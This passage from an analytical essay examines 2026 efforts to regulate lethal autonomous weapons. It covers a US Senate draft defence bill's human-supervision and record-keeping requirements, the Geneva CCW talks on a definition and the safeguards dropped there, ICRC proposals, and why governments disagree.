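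A supplier's limit on the use of its own product is another possible safeguard, since it can apply before an army has built anything. Just Security describes the February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as partly about the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A limit on "fully autonomous" use, in the directive's sense, would not cover Claude's reported work in Maven during the war with Iran, where people approved the targets it had helped to prioritise. Such a limit would therefore guard against unsupervised target selection but not against hasty approval.

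### The Senate committee's provisions

The Senate committee finished its draft of the defence bill on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that the text on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds some content to it. Systems would have to:

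- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement
- let people take manual control through a fail-safe
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

Stored records of each recommendation, its sources and the time each reviewer spent on it wouldn't stop an attack in progress, but investigators could use them to find out which step went wrong. After the attack on the school in Minab, journalists had to piece together from anonymous sources whether Maven had recommended the target and who had ignored warnings about old data. Such records would have settled much of this. They would also make it easier to get someone to investigate wrong engagements, which is the hardest part of measuring them.

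The first two requirements are hard to reconcile with weapons that operate beyond radio range. A strict reading would rule out weapons such as the Harpy, which nobody supervises during its search. A looser reading might allow a weapon whose link an enemy has jammed, or count a timer that ends the search as a means of termination. The committee doesn't seem to have wanted the strict reading, because it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

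The draft would turn the directive's senior review into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting a policy. It would also make the shrinking operational test office responsible for checking that these systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. A separate clause would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out another senator's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

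### What governments agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that on 4 September 2026 the states agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use. The experts' mandate was to draw up elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be a treaty, so the agreed text is not legally binding.

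*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said a few hours before the group adopted the report that the definition depends on what a system can do and not on its purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. The definition would therefore include weapons that people control closely. An Altius would fall under it if the drone can complete an attack by itself, even if an operator approves every target. Basing the definition on capability helps inspectors, because they can examine a drone's software more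 easily than past orders about its use.

In den Bosch also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group of targets. A weapon told to attack any tank it finds still counts as autonomous, because it chooses among the tanks, but a weapon sent against a particular formation that the commander identified does not. The distinction is close to the American one and would raise the same difficulty if the formation scattered before the drones arrived.

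Sari's main worry is the word "combination". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which limited the definition to parts a weapon needs to work. The adopted wording requires only that they be "operating together". In a network of sensors, analysis programs and weapons, the program that picks out a target may change from one attack to the next. Sari thinks equipment that isn't a weapon might then need a legal review just because it can feed data to one, and he isn't sure governments intended this. Such reviews might still be useful, since targeting mistakes often start in databases and analysis software, as at Minab.

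In den Bosch summarised the remaining elements the following week, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They affirm that the law of war applies to these weapons and set out related prohibitions. They require control and human judgment to ensure that users obey the law, and specify how people exercise both. They also cover responsibility and accountability, and include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects in different circumstances.

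The wording on control was a compromise. In March 2026, American delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. They argued that existing law doesn't require a fixed standard of control and that such a standard could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. By September, the American and Turkish delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment", which leaves unspecified who or what exercises control. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly. If setting a weapon's limits before launch counts as indirect control, the requirement applies to unsupervised weapons but does not prohibit them.

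### What they left out

Negotiators dropped several safeguards before reaching consensus. The December 2025 draft said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but allowed them to keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch deleted the corresponding paragraph on 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, records his explanation that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

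After the adoption, France said the report also lacked rules on legal reviews of modified weapons, on weapons that alter their own mission parameters, on the technical features of tests, and on how to put accountability into practice. The first two matter most for error rates, because a test result applies only to the version tested and a limit protects nobody if the weapon can change it. The American delegation also listed the review of modifications among the issues that needed more time. The Pentagon's directive already has a rule on this, so the United States apparently had no difficulty with the idea itself.

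Panama complained that the report had no practical guidance on applying human judgment and control, which seems to conflict with In den Bosch's summary. The two may have disagreed about how much detail counts as guidance. The ICRC had warned in August that the level of detail in the draft at the time "must not be lost".

The ICRC also proposed two additions. One would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and military radars. The ICRC wrote that earlier drafts had contained the second limit. The December 2025 wording was "military objects", which is less clear because a bus full of soldiers is also a military objective while they are on board.

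The two additions would prevent different errors. The ban on targeting people responds to the difficulty of judging from sensor readings whether someone is wounded, surrendering or a civilian. It wouldn't protect a lorry driver, because the target profile would represent the lorry. The limit to objectives that are military by nature would protect the driver, and would rule out Deveraux's aerial minefield that attacks any convoy of three vehicles. It would still allow a minefield that attacks only tanks.

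The ICRC had two further reasons for the ban. Police forces might adopt weapons that target people, even though human rights law permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify these weapons. Both concerns would remain even if recognition software became very accurate.

Both additions have a military drawback. They would rule out unsupervised attacks on enemy ammunition carried in ordinary lorries and on infantry in open desert with no civilians for miles. People could still attack these targets with weapons under their own control, but perhaps not where jamming cuts the links. The drawback seems worth accepting for lorries near civilian traffic. The ban is harder to justify for infantry in an empty desert, where it depends more on the problem of surrender and the risk that the weapons will spread than on mistaken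 identity.

### Why governments disagree

Most of the public dispute is about whether existing law is enough. Russia's delegate said in September that it is, and that he saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. He argued that autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce harm, but no published comparison of error rates supports this so far, and Russia has an interest in the outcome as the likely user of the V2U. He also argued that each state should choose its own methods of human control, which would let a state call almost any arrangement controlled.

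The United States also relies heavily on existing law but wants to work out in detail how it applies. Its delegates asked for a multi-year mandate, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about each state's practices. These exchanges could help with error rates if armies shared test results, though states seldom publish such results even at home.

Turkey joined the consensus with many reservations. It opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Its delegate said that phrases with "must" only reflect obligations a state already has, and that Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Turkey reads the text as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a person has authorised, without constant direct human control. Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, also wanted assurance that no state would have to share source code or training data.

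China welcomed the report and called for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but gave few reasons at the September meeting. India asked for more time and warned against stigmatising new technology.

Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol to start immediately. Its delegate argued that states needed legal clarity to avoid a "myriad of national approaches", and that after ten years, another round of discussion would settle nothing. He also objected that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The argument for clarity is a good one for weapons whose lawfulness depends so much on a commander's forecast. It is weaker if the states that build most of the weapons stay outside the treaty. This is partly why South Africa, which also wanted a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks to another forum.

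Campaign groups also pressed for negotiations. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that seeks a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch conceded that the adopted report did not reflect all the progress in the talks, but called it a sufficient foundation for starting negotiations.

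The treaty's members met again in November and on the 21st failed to agree on such negotiations. They instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was adequate. Austria and six other states led the push for a binding protocol, and by the November meeting Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

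Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay in prohibiting weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, called that prohibition urgent on 3 December. Under the consensus rule, a single state can still block the prohibition in 2028.
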